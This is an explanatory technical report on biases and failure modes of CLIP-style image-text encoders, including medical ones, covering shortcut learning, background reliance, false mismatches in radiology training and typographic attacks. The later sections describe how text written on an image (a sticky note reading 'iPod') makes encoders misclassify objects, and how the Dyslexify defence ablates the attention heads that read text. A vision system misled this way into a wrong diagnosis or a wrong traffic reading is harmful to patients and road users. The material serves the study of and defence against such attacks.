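# Biases and failure modes of contrastive image-text encoders in medicine and other high-stakes uses

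## How contrastive image-text encoders match pictures with words

A contrastive image-text encoder is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, that together score how well a picture matches a piece of text. OpenAI released the best-known one, CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), in January 2021. Because the text can be anything, one encoder can sort holiday photographs, search a shop's catalogue, or compare how well "melanoma" and "benign mole" match a photograph of skin, all without retraining. Researchers have since trained versions on X-rays, skin photographs and tissue slides, and developers build the image network into larger systems that answer questions about pictures.

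### Two networks and one score

The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, an ordered list of several hundred numbers. The text encoder turns a text into a vector with the same number of entries. These vectors are called embeddings. The model then scales both to length one, so that only their directions affect the similarity score. The score is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For vectors of length one, this equals the dot product, calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results.

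Neither network receives the other's input. An X-ray gets the same embedding whether the text beside it reads "pneumonia" or "a dog on a beach", and the model compares picture and text only through a single dot product of their embeddings. This saves computation, since a hospital could embed its whole archive once and then search it with any new sentence. But the picture's vector must already contain any information about the picture that a later search depends on.

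Scores are rarely close to 1, even for good matches, because image embeddings and text embeddings tend to sit in separate regions of the space. *BiCLIP* (2026) reports that this "modality gap" persists in both CLIP and its successor SigLIP, and proposes a transformation to close it. A score of 0.26 therefore means little until it is compared with the scores of other texts for the same picture.

### The contrastive loss

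Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They first tried to train a network to write the caption of each image, but it learned slowly. They then switched to the easier task of picking out which caption belongs to which image, which proved four times as efficient as even predicting the caption's words without regard to order.

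Training proceeds in batches. From N image-text pairs the two networks compute all N × N similarity scores, and each update raises the N scores of the true pairs and lowers the other N² − N. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, which makes for just over a billion wrong pairings in each. With x_i for the embedding of image i and y_i for the embedding of its text, the loss that training minimises is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{\,t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\,t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{\,t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\,t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

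Each fraction is a softmax, which turns a set of scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The first gives the probability of the right text for image i among all texts in the batch, and the second gives the probability of the right image for text i. The factor t = 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, controls how strongly differences in score affect these probabilities. Training adjusts t along with the model's other parameters. Radford and colleagues started τ at 0.07, or t at about 14, and capped t at 100 because training became unstable beyond that.

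Two features of this formula help explain the failures described later. First, any cue that helps the model pick the right caption out of the batch lowers the loss, whether or not the cue is medically relevant. Second, the loss treats every other text in the batch as wrong. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* that this assumption is noisy and imperfect. The problem is worse in medicine, where two normal chest X-rays could often swap reports without making either report false. In *MedHEB*, a benchmark of medical retrieval, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained their own model and left out of the loss any "wrong" candidate that scored well above the official match, to avoid penalizing sound comparisons.

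SigLIP, the Google DeepMind encoder that Zhai and colleagues introduced, replaces the softmax with a separate yes-or-no classification of each of the N² pairings, so the loss for one pairing no longer depends on the rest of the batch. This sigmoid loss does clearly better than the softmax loss with batches below about 16,000 pairs, and its advantage shrinks as batches grow. The two methods mostly stop differing in use, because developers typically run SigLIP's scores through a softmax anyway.

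### Inside the image encoder

Radford and colleagues tried two designs for the image network. Nearly all encoders of this family now use one of them, the vision transformer, according to the review of earlier work in *When Does Sharing Work?* (2026). Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced this design in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, adapting the transformer from language to images with few changes.

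The network first cuts the image into square patches, which serve the same role as words in a sentence. The label "ViT-L/14" on a CLIP model means a large vision transformer with patches of 14 by 14 pixels, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 256 patches. With 32-pixel patches, the same image yields only 49, and a small lesion may fall inside a single patch. The network turns each patch into a vector and adds a second vector that marks the patch's position.

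These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between positions, and a small network that works on each position separately. Both steps add their output to the existing vector. The final vector is therefore the sum of all the layers' contributions, so an embedding can later be separated into those contributions.

The attention step runs several attention heads in parallel. For each position, a head computes a weight for every other position and combines their information according to those weights. The base-size model of Dosovitskiy and colleagues has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and the large one has 24 layers with 16 heads each, or 384 heads in all.

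CLIP's vision transformers process the image patches along with a class token, an extra vector that corresponds to no part of the picture and gathers information about the whole image across the layers. A linear map then converts the token's final state into the image embedding. The original SigLIP encoders have no class token, so interpretability tools that read it must be adapted to work on them, and the experiments in *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) needed a specially trained variant. Like the original, SigLIP 2 computes its embedding by attention pooling, a learned weighted combination over the patches.

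The text encoder is also a transformer, and a small one. CLIP's has 12 layers and accepts at most 76 tokens (words or pieces of words), while SigLIP 2's accepts at most 64. These limits leave enough room for a one-line caption but often not for a full radiology report.

### Classifying, searching and probing

Zero-shot classification needs no labelled examples. The user writes a short text for each possible label, the encoder scores how well each text matches the image, and the label with the highest score becomes the prediction. Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a standard test with a thousand everyday categories, matching an older network trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet pictures. Their results were much weaker on specialised tasks, such as detecting tumours in lymph-node tissue. They point out that testing without examples may be unreasonable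 when the learner has no experience of such images, and that most people would also fail.

Suppose a photograph of a skin lesion scores 0.26 with "melanoma" and 0.24 with "benign mole". (The numbers are invented, but of a realistic size.) The two angles are about 75 and 76 degrees. With a scale factor t of 100 the scores become 26 and 24, and the softmax gives melanoma

$$\frac{e^{26}}{e^{26}+e^{24}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2}}\approx 0.88$$

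or 88% against 12%. Now let something lower the first score by 0.04, to 0.22. The split becomes 12% against 88%, and the patient goes home.

A shift of 0.04 is a fiftieth of the range a cosine can take. Small shifts in score can flip a decision, and the new output looks just as confident as the old one. Rewording the labels can cause such a flip even when the picture stays the same. Radford and colleagues found that writing "A photo of a" before each ImageNet label raised accuracy by 1.3 points, and that averaging over 80 such phrasings added another 3.5. The first gain means that wording alone changed the answer on at least 1.3% of the images.

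The 88% is melanoma's share among the labels offered, at one particular scale, not the chance of cancer. With t at 14, where CLIP's training began, the same two scores give 57% for melanoma and 43% for mole. At the original scale, adding a third label that also scored 0.26 would lower melanoma's share to 47%. With only the melanoma and mole labels, the percentages would add up to 100 even for a photograph of a sofa.

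Retrieval uses the same scores to rank images for a text query or texts for an image. On COCO, a set of captioned everyday photographs, CLIP's ViT-L/14 model ranks the right picture first for 36.5% of captions. The newer encoder that Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built at Google DeepMind and describe in *TIPSv2* does so for 60.7%. Medical collections are harder. In tests by Li and colleagues, the general-purpose encoder SigLIP ranked the right report first for only 5% of images, averaged over seven tasks. That figure somewhat understates SigLIP's performance, because the benchmark accepts only one answer per query even where other reports would fit.

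A linear probe, unlike zero-shot classification, requires labelled examples, which are used to train a simple classifier on the frozen image encoder's embeddings (or on the activations of an inner layer). The text encoder is not used. In the comparison by Cao and colleagues, the ViT-L/14 CLIP model scores 75.5% on ImageNet with zero-shot classification and 84.3% with a probe. On most of the datasets that Radford and colleagues tried, the probe led by 10 to 25 points. The embedding therefore holds information that matching against text does not recover, so a poor zero-shot result on a disease is weak evidence that the image encoder's embeddings lack information about it. A probe can also succeed by using information in the embedding that nobody would want a diagnosis to depend on.

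Medical studies report errors in several ways. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The false-negative rate is the share of ill patients whom the system classifies as healthy, and it depends on the chosen threshold. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match outcomes. If a system is well calibrated, about 88% of the cases it gives a probability of 88% turn out positive.

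If a change of camera lowered every image's melanoma score by 0.04 and left the mole scores unchanged, the false-negative rate could rise sharply. But an AUROC computed from the melanoma score would stay the same, because the order of the patients would not change.

### Encoders in use in 2026

OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, is still in use. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) paired each of 70 vision encoders with three small language models and ranked the 210 resulting systems on eleven benchmarks. SigLIP 2 models took the first eleven places. The best system with OpenAI's CLIP came 25th, averaging 49.8 against the winner's 55.0, a small gap for an encoder that old. Other current families include Meta's MetaCLIP and Perception Encoder. No family leads on every task. For example, TIPSv2 beats the largest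 SigLIP 2 at retrieval on COCO but trails it by about four points at zero-shot classification on ImageNet.

| Encoder | Training data |
|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 million image-text pairs from the web, which OpenAI has not released |
| OpenCLIP | Public web collections, among them LAION-400M, LAION-2B and DataComp-1B |
| MetaCLIP | 400 million or 2.5 billion web pairs, depending on the version |
| SigLIP 2 | WebLI: 10 billion web images and 12 billion alt-texts in 109 languages |
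| TIPSv2 | 116 million web images, with web captions and machine-written ones |
| CheXzero | Chest X-rays with radiologists' reports, starting from CLIP |
| MedCLIP | Chest X-rays and reports, matched by the findings they share |
| PubMedCLIP | Radiology images and captions from PubMed articles, starting from CLIP |
| BiomedCLIP | Figures and captions of many kinds from articles in PubMed Central |
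| WhyLesionCLIP | Skin-lesion images with machine-written descriptions, starting from OpenCLIP |
| CONCH | Microscope images of tissue with captions |
| MedSigLIP | 33 million medical pairs, mostly tissue patches, starting from SigLIP |

Alt-text is the description that a web page attaches to an image for readers who cannot see it. The web encoders differ in size, training data and training tasks. For *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) took 90% of their image-text pairs from English-language pages, filtered the data to weaken associations with sensitive attributes, and supplemented the matching task with others, such as captioning and filling in masked patches.

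An encoder called "medical" may also be trained on quite varied data. Google's *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) lists about 32.6 million tissue-slide patches, some 231,000 chest X-rays and about 53,000 skin images among the image-text pairs used to tune SigLIP into MedSigLIP. The medical data had a weight of only 2% in this tuning. The rest was SigLIP's original data, including web pairs, which Google kept to preserve what the encoder could already do. Any unwanted associations SigLIP had learned from the web could therefore easily have survived.

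Generative vision-language models write their own text, whereas an image-text encoder can only score text it is given, but many generative models contain such an encoder. MedGemma, Google's open medical model, uses the same encoder as MedSigLIP. It turns each picture into 256 vectors instead of a single embedding and feeds them to a language model together with the user's question, so the picture and question interact. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a successor that keeps this encoder frozen, so further training of the language model cannot recover information that the encoder leaves out. Outsiders often cannot tell what a closed system contains. *MedGemma vs GPT-4* (2025) notes, for example, that OpenAI never disclosed GPT-4's image encoder.

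### Bias, shortcuts and brittle matching

In this report, bias means a systematic difference in scores or errors between groups of people. An encoder that misses the same disease more often in one group than in another is biased in this sense, even if its average accuracy is high and no one intended the difference.

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but isn't what the model is meant to recognize. The standard example is the chest drain. Doctors treat collapsed lungs with drains, so a drain on an X-ray is good evidence of a collapse. An encoder that has learned to match "collapsed lung" with the drain will do well on a test set full of treated patients but fail on untreated patients, who are the ones who need the diagnosis.

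Matching is brittle when the score does not track the meaning. The score may change sharply when nothing relevant has changed, for instance because someone has written a word on the picture, or barely change when the meaning is reversed, as between "melanoma" and "no melanoma". The faults overlap in practice. If one hospital photographs its lesions with a ruler in the frame and mostly treats older patients, an encoder that uses the ruler as a shortcut will have error rates that differ by age.

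## How training on captions teaches shortcuts

Any cue that separates the pairs in a batch lowers the contrastive loss, and a small batch shows how little that can require.

### A batch that the background solves

A hypothetical training batch contains four photographs: a cow in a meadow, a camel in a desert, a duck on a pond and a polar bear on snow. Each caption names only the animal, such as "a cow". Early in training, all sixteen image-caption similarity scores are about equal, so each caption gets a probability of about 1/4 for each photograph, and the loss is about log 4, or 1.39.

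Suppose the image encoder now registers only the background. The text encoder can adapt to this by moving "a cow" towards the vector for green, "a camel" towards the vector for sand, and so on. Say the true pairs reach a score of 0.30 while the wrong ones stay at 0.10. With the scale factor t at 100, each picture's own caption gets the probability

$$p=\frac{e^{30}}{e^{30}+3e^{10}}=\frac{1}{1+3e^{-20}}\approx 0.999999994$$

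and the loss is about six billionths. The encoder has solved the batch without any information about animals.

The encoder also stops learning, because its gradients vanish. The derivative of a picture's loss, −log p, is t(p − 1) with respect to the score of its own caption, and t times the caption's probability with respect to the score of each wrong one. With p this close to 1, all of these are practically zero, so nothing in the batch trains the encoder to use humps or hooves. Given a cow on a beach, it would pick "a camel" with near certainty.

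Real batches are harder to solve using the background alone. If a sheep in a meadow is added, an encoder that relies on the background has to guess evenly between cow and sheep, which gives a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, on each of those two pictures. CLIP's far larger batches must have contained many meadows, so training did encourage the encoder to use features of the animals. But green is still useful because it rules out the camel, the duck and the bear. A trained encoder will therefore probably use both animal and background, and do worst when the two suggest different captions.

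### Planted identifiers

In *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) tested how far training on captions can teach shortcuts by adding one to the data. They used COCO and a similar collection, Flickr30k, which both have five captions per photograph. They gave each photograph a unique number, pasted it across the top of the picture as handwritten digits, appended it to the captions, and changed nothing else. They fine-tuned CLIP on these pairs and trained VSE++, a smaller and older model, from scratch.

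With the numbers present at test time, both models matched pictures and captions perfectly. Without them, CLIP ranked a correct caption first for 13.6% of COCO pictures, compared with 63.8% after fine-tuning on ordinary pairs. On Flickr30k, the figures were 57.2% and 86.9%. VSE++ dropped to about zero on both datasets. Numbers on the pictures alone or the captions alone did little or no harm, so the damage came from having a cue on both sides that the models could match.

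CLIP lost much of its existing ability to match these photographs once an easier cue was available, and its overall retrieval score fell below its level before any fine-tuning. This is a concern for medical encoders built by fine-tuning a general one on a smaller collection, such as CheXzero and PubMedCLIP.

Bleeker and colleagues tried two remedies. Latent target decoding adds a second task, in which the model must use its own caption embedding to reconstruct the one produced by a separate language model. This raised CLIP's result on Flickr30k from 57.2% to 64.0%, and VSE++'s from 0.1% to 24.7%. Implicit feature modification perturbs the features the encoder uses to tell pairs apart, so that it has to find others. This helped CLIP more, raising its result from 57.9% to 73.8% in a separate set of runs, but did not help VSE++. Neither remedy came close to restoring the lost performance on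 COCO.

These results describe a worst case, because a unique number on every pair is a perfect cue and no natural collection has one. Developers later added tasks to the matching loss on a much larger scale, as Google did with captioning in SigLIP 2, and researchers began looking for shortcuts that occur naturally in captions.

### What captions mention and leave out

Two captions of the same photograph can both be correct but mention different details. For example, "a couple of boats and a red car" includes the car's colour, while "a couple of boats and car on a street" includes the street. Bleeker and colleagues prove that contrastive training on such captions yields image embeddings that contain only the minimum information needed to match images with captions, never everything the captions jointly describe. The proof assumes that training leaves only what the image shares with the current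 caption, but they acknowledge that no explicit term in the loss enforces this. Real embeddings keep more than that, judging by how often linear probes outperform zero-shot classification. Even so, details that captions rarely mention rarely help to lower the loss, so training does little to preserve them.

Naming the background in training captions can make a model rely on it more. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested this by fine-tuning a ViT-B/16 CLIP on pictures of nine kinds of object, each of which appeared mostly on its own background colour. Before fine-tuning, the model's accuracy was 71.2% when the objects appeared on other objects' colours. After fine-tuning with captions that named only the object, accuracy was 21.0% on these swapped colours and 97.9% on the familiar ones. With captions that also named the colour,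 accuracy on the swapped colours was 1.7%. This fits the contrastive loss, since naming the colour makes it a better cue for matching images to captions. But ordinary training on labels gave 1.3% on the swapped colours, so the weakness isn't peculiar to that loss.

Longer captions mention more, but Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) found in *CLIP Is Shortsighted* that they introduce their own shortcut. Long captions usually open with a sentence that summarizes the picture, then add detail. That first sentence is often enough to find the right picture in a batch, so training puts little pressure on the model to learn from the rest.

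In a test of Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned to accept texts of up to 248 tokens, on photographs with detailed descriptions, deleting the first sentence of each description reduced how often the model ranked the right picture first by 17.1 percentage points. Some of that drop is expected because the deletion removes information. But swapping the first and fourth sentences removes no information, and it still caused a drop of 9.7 points. On average, a picture even had a higher similarity score with the summary alone (0.320) than with the full description (0.308), although the full description adds correct detail.

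To reduce this bias, Lavoie and colleagues trained DeBias-CLIP on the full caption together with a second text, made from a random selection of the later sentences and shifted to later positions by padding. This reduced the drop from the swap to 3.5 points for a model that started from OpenAI's CLIP. For models that started from SigLIP and SigLIP 2, the drop was still 6.1 and 6.5 points, so SigLIP 2's extra training tasks evidently hadn't removed the bias. Lavoie and colleagues worked with everyday scenes, but radiology reports usually put their summary, the "impression", at the end, where an encoder with this bias would make least use of it.

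### False mismatches in medical batches

*Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining* (2026) counts how often the loss treats a true match as a mismatch in MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of chest X-rays and reports from a Boston hospital. In a batch of 128, the sentence "No lung opacity" was also true of 85 other patients' images on average, or two thirds of the supposed mismatches. The share was 10.8% for "Lung opacity" and 1.6% for "fracture". Increasing the batch size to 1,024 hardly changed these shares. The paper argues that even the small figure for fractures matters, because rare findings already give the encoder so little to learn from.

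Each false mismatch lowers the score between an image of a clear lung and a true statement that the lung is clear. It may also encourage shortcuts, because an encoder has to use something other than the finding to tell apart two patients who share it. If one scanner left a faint mark on its images and the radiologists who used it favoured a certain phrase, the encoder could lower its loss by linking the mark to the phrase.

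*MedCLIP* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) addressed this by changing what counts as a match. Its software splits reports into sentences and finds terms from the Unified Medical Language System, a large standard vocabulary, keeping 14 main types. Each sentence becomes a list of ones and zeros that records which types it contains, and each image gets a similar list from its diagnostic labels. The cosine similarities between the images' lists and the sentences' lists form a matrix, and a softmax along each row turns them into the probabilities that the encoder is trained to reproduce.

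Suppose an image shows fluid in the lungs and fluid around them, and a batch holds four sentences. One mentions both findings, one mentions only one of them, and two mention neither. The cosines are 1, 0.71, 0 and 0, and the targets are about 40%, 30%, 15% and 15%. The ordinary loss would set the target at 100% for the sentence from the patient's own report and 0% for the others, even if they were also true of the image.

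Because the matrix needs only labels and terms, MedCLIP could also learn from images without reports. In a zero-shot test with five chest findings, where guessing gives 20%, CLIP scored 20.2%, the earlier medical encoders ConVIRT and GLoRIA scored 41.9% and 43.3%, and MedCLIP scored 59.4%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of false mismatches, because MedCLIP trained directly on diagnostic labels for the findings in the test, which would probably have helped with any loss function.

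The matrix is also too coarse to distinguish a small pool of fluid on the left from a massive one on the right if both reduce to the same term. The 2026 paper goes further by giving partial credit according to how many of a report's individual statements fit the image. Cues that really do accompany a disease, such as chest drains, remain just as useful under the matrix's new targets.

### Animals on unusual backgrounds

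CounterAnimal, a test set that Wang, Lin and colleagues built from wildlife photographs, contains real cases like the cow on the beach. They labelled the backgrounds by hand, ran a CLIP model on the photographs, and kept 45 kinds of animal for which its accuracy differed by more than five percentage points between backgrounds. They put photographs with each animal's highest-accuracy background in an easy group (7,174 photographs) and those with its lowest-accuracy background in a hard group (5,926).

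This CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass. For vultures, the figures were 87.8% against the sky and 41.8% in trees. Averaged over all animals, accuracy fell from 67.1% on the easier group of photographs to 37.0% on the harder group. These figures exaggerate the effect because the groups were chosen using the same model, but every other CLIP model tested on the full comparison also did worse on the harder group. The likely source is the training data. Among the top hundred results for polar bears in a search of LAION-5B, a related web collection, 17 usable photographs had snow behind the bear and one had grass. The pattern doesn't hold for every animal, since arctic foxes appeared on grass slightly more often than on snow.

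Classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels lost less accuracy than comparable CLIP models when Wang, Lin and colleagues used CLIP to select the test data, but more when they used an ImageNet classifier instead. Taken alone, the first result seems to contradict earlier findings that CLIP was unusually robust.

| Model | Accuracy, easy → hard, groups picked with CLIP | Accuracy, easy → hard, groups picked with an ImageNet classifier |
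|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 69.1% → 45.6% | 67.0% → 47.1% |
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 73.1% → 56.6% | 73.5% → 56.6% |
| ImageNet classifier, ViT-B/32 | 79.8% → 64.4% | 78.3% → 55.4% |
| ImageNet classifier, ViT-B/16 | 85.0% → 75.0% | 85.1% → 66.6% |

Each family of models does relatively badly on the backgrounds that its own training made misleading. So the test can't show which family is more robust in general, and a benchmark built around one model's weaknesses may miss another's.

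Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi raise a more basic objection in *Concept Regions Matter*. A photograph in the hard group may also show the animal from an odd angle or at a smaller size, so a fall in accuracy needn't come from the background. They grouped image patches into regions and measured each region's effect on the score to check whether CLIP's wrong answers came from the animal or its surroundings. CLIP got 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones wrong, but the background drove only 6.2% of the errors in the easy group and 7.3% in the hard group. Most errors were confusions between similar species, such as jaguar and cheetah. By these figures, background-driven errors rose from about 2.0% of the easy photographs to 3.4% of the hard ones, which explains only about a tenth of the gap in accuracy.

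The estimate of errors caused by the background is probably too low. If a polar bear's shape supplies most of the score for both "polar bear" and "brown bear", a little grass in the background can decide between them. The method would attribute the answer to the animal and count the error as a confusion between species, even though the model would have classified the same bear correctly on snow.

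Putting the same animal on different backgrounds avoids the problem. The Waterbirds dataset does this by pasting cut-out birds onto land and water scenes. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that on this dataset, OpenAI's CLIP correctly classified 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% on land, and 99.1% of landbirds on land and 90.5% on water. The pasted birds look artificial on both backgrounds, so these gaps are better evidence of background reliance than CounterAnimal's larger ones.

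### Larger models and cleaner data

On CounterAnimal, larger models lose less accuracy. Among encoders trained on LAION-2B, the drop shrinks from 24.2 points for ViT-B/32 to 16.0 for ViT-L/14 and 10.6 for the much larger ViT-bigG/14. *From What to How* (2025) likewise finds that larger CLIP models are better at scoring true members of a class above misleading images. More data of the same quality helps little. Going from LAION-400M to LAION-2B reduces the drop for ViT-L/14 only from 17.6 points to 16.0. Stricter filtering seems to help more, as the drop is 9.4 points for a ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp-1B.

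The results of Agarwal and colleagues are less encouraging. On their benchmark, which places objects on varied synthetic backgrounds, accuracy rises from 47.9% for OpenAI's ViT-B/32 to 56.5% for its ViT-L/14, but the share of errors due to the background also rises, from 14.0% to 17.1%. Multiplying this share by the error rate shows that the background causes errors on about 7% of images for both models. They conclude that curated data reduces reliance on the background, but their numbers are mixed. By the same calculation, training on DataComp-1B instead of OpenAI's data lowers the figure to about 6% for ViT-L/14 but raises it to about 10% for ViT-B/32.

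The two sets of results are compatible if larger models are mainly better at telling similar species apart. The gap on CounterAnimal would then shrink because the encoder relies less on the background to identify the animal, though it would still use it. Filtering the training data could also help by removing some of the misleading pairings, but only if the filter happens to target them. A hospital that chooses a larger encoder can therefore expect fewer errors overall, but it has no good reason to assume that none of the remaining errors come from shortcuts.

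## When text inside an image overrides what it shows

Training on captions rewards an encoder for using the writing in a picture, even when no one planted it as a cue. Two months after CLIP's release, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) showed in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* that a handwritten label can make CLIP misname an object. In one example, highlighted by the technology news site The Decoder, CLIP mistook an apple for an iPod because a note in the picture read "iPod". Researchers call it a typographic attack when someone places words in an image so that the encoder responds to them instead of the object. OpenAI noted at the time that such an attack requires only pen and paper.

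Goh and colleagues traced the effect to single neurons, units inside the network whose output rises for certain inputs. One neuron responded to pictures of spiders, the written word "spider" and Spider-Man. Another responded to both piggy banks and a string of dollar signs. The researchers got CLIP to classify a dog as a piggy bank by triggering this second neuron. Its output alone is not enough to determine whether a picture showed a piggy bank or dollar signs.

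CLIP learned to read text in images without anyone setting out to teach it. *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* (2025) attributes this to captions that repeat the words visible in the picture. If a jar's label and its caption both include the word "honey", the model can pick the right pair out of the batch by matching the two words. The numbers that Bleeker and colleagues planted provided the same kind of shortcut because they appeared in both image and caption. Unlike those numbers, a label usually describes what the image shows, so reading it often gives the right answer.

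The failure is also partly due to the labels the test offers. If the only choices are "apple" and "iPod", the best description, an apple with a note that reads "iPod", is missing, and a higher score for "iPod" does reflect something in the picture. The result is still unhelpful to a user who wants to know what the object is.

### Ninety-nine encoders and a sticky note

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) measures this weakness across many models using 1,162 photographs of objects, each with an unrelated English word or phrase on a sticky note beside it. Nine people took the photographs with their own phones. The set covers 660 kinds of object and 206 words or phrases, including traffic terms such as "no left turn" that could mislead a robot or a self-driving car. Each photograph has two altered copies. One hides the writing with paint in the note's own colour, and the other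 replaces the handwriting with a computer font. All three versions include the note, so a difference in accuracy comes from the writing.

Each encoder chose between two labels, the object and the written word, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Handwriting lowered accuracy by an average of 26 points across 99 encoders, and the computer font lowered it by 36. The average understates the problem for capable encoders because it includes 13 encoders with little training. Their accuracy changed by less than two points, presumably because they had never learned to recognize written words.

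| Encoder and training data | Word hidden | Handwritten word | Typed word |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 96.5% | 60.8% | 33.6% |
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 99.1% | 40.1% | 26.6% |
| MetaCLIP, ViT-L/14, 400 million pairs | 98.7% | 57.7% | 39.6% |
| OpenCLIP, ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 99.1% | 62.5% | 48.2% |
| SigLIP, ViT-L/16 | 99.6% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| OpenCLIP, ViT-B/16, CommonPool unfiltered | 98.0% | 88.7% | 81.7% |
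| OpenCLIP, ViT-B/16, CommonPool filtered by CLIP score | 98.5% | 71.2% | 62.5% |

A result below 50% means the encoder chose the written word more often than the object. OpenAI's own models did worst, and SigLIP models were among the best of the well-trained ones. When Westerhoff and colleagues compared SigLIP and CLIP models trained on the same captions, SigLIP still led by 75.8% to 69.0%, so its advantage doesn't come only from its data. However, each figure averages only two models.

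The models in the last two rows of the table have the same architecture and the same amount of training. Both were trained on CommonPool, a large web collection, but the second used only the pairs to which OpenAI's CLIP had given high similarity scores. The model trained on the filtered data did nearly 18 points worse. CLIP probably gives high scores to pairs whose captions repeat words in the picture. If so, the filter selects the pairs that train a model to read text in images, and developers who clean their data with CLIP may be passing its weakness on to their own models.

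Comparisons between encoders with different amounts of training are less reliable, since some may look robust only because they can't yet read text well. A ViT-B/16 trained on the large version of the DataComp collection scored 80.1% on the test with handwritten words, while one trained for about ten times as long on the extra-large version scored 68.4%.

The number of parameters made no visible difference to how easily text in an image misled the encoder. Smaller patches tended to make encoders more vulnerable, perhaps because they keep letters legible. This complicates medical use, where encoders may also need small patches to detect small lesions.

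### How a word reaches the embedding

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, looked for the parts of the network that cause text to override what an image shows. They took pictures from 100 ImageNet categories and printed the name of a wrong category on each. They then trained two linear probes on the class token at every layer, one to predict the object and the other to predict the printed word.

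Accuracy for the object rose gradually from layer to layer. Accuracy for the word stayed low through the early layers, then climbed abruptly in the second half of the network, to above 99% at the final layer in every model. The attention steps raised both accuracies, while the small networks between those steps tended to lower them. Because attention moves information between positions, Hufe and colleagues suspected that certain attention heads copy the word from the image patches to the class token.

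To find these heads they defined a typographic attention score. When head *h* updates the class token for image *x*, it gives patch *t* a weight A_{h,t}(x). Let m_t be 1 for patches that contain text and 0 for the others. The score is

$$T_h=\sum_{x\in D}\frac{\sum_t m_t\,A_{h,t}(x)}{\sum_t A_{h,t}(x)}$$

Each fraction is the share of the head's attention to the picture that falls on text, and the sum runs over a dataset D of 10,000 photographs with a word added at the bottom. The score leaves out the class token's attention to itself. Suppose a head puts 0.3 of its attention on text patches, 0.1 on other patches and 0.6 on the class token. Its fraction is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. If the text region fills the bottom two of 14 rows of patches, a head that spreads its attention evenly over the picture gets 2/14, or about 0.14.

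In the base-size model, only a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the mean, all of them in the second half of the network. The word probe's accuracy began to rise steeply just after the layers that contain them. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because all the words were at the bottom of the picture, and a head that always attends there would also score highly.

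The highest-scoring head in this model seems to respond to writing. It attended more to the patches when a picture contained added text, and otherwise more to the class token, which effectively does nothing. The ordinary ImageNet pictures that drew unusually high attention contained watermarks or copyright tags. The head's total attention to the patches separated pictures with added words from those without at an AUROC of 0.887, even though some of the pictures counted as wordless did contain words.

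Hufe and colleagues then directly changed the attention in the heads they had selected (by the procedure described below). They set the class token's attention to itself to α and rescaled its attention to the patches to add up to 1 − α. As α rose from 0 to 1, the probability of the printed label fell and that of the true object rose. The image and the network's weights stayed the same, so these heads must help cause the failure.

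### Switching off the reading heads

Dyslexify, the defence that Hufe and colleagues built on this finding, zeroes what selected attention heads contribute to the class token. An invented example shows why this can work. Suppose the heads that read text raise the score of "iPod" by 0.06 relative to "apple", and the rest of the network favours "apple" by 0.04. "iPod" then scores higher by 0.02, but without those heads "apple" would score higher by 0.04.

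A greedy search chooses which heads to remove. It ranks all heads by their typographic attention score and then goes down the list. With C for the heads removed so far and Acc for accuracy, it computes two numbers for each candidate *h*:

$$\Delta_{\text{typo}}=\text{Acc}_{\text{typo}}(C\cup h)-\text{Acc}_{\text{typo}}(C)$$

$$\Delta_{\text{img}}=\text{Acc}_{\text{img}}(\varnothing)-\text{Acc}_{\text{img}}(C\cup h)$$

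The first is the accuracy gained on pictures with misleading words by also removing *h*. The second is the total accuracy lost so far on ordinary pictures, compared with the intact model.

1. If the gain is zero or negative, the search skips the head. It stops after ten skips in a row.
2. If there is a gain but the total loss has reached one percentage point, the search stops.
3. Otherwise it adds the head to C and moves on.

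Because the misleading words appear at random positions, testing on them should exclude heads that merely attend to the bottom of a picture. But a search that removes one head at a time could miss redundant heads. If either of two heads is enough to carry the word, removing just one brings no gain, so the search will skip both.

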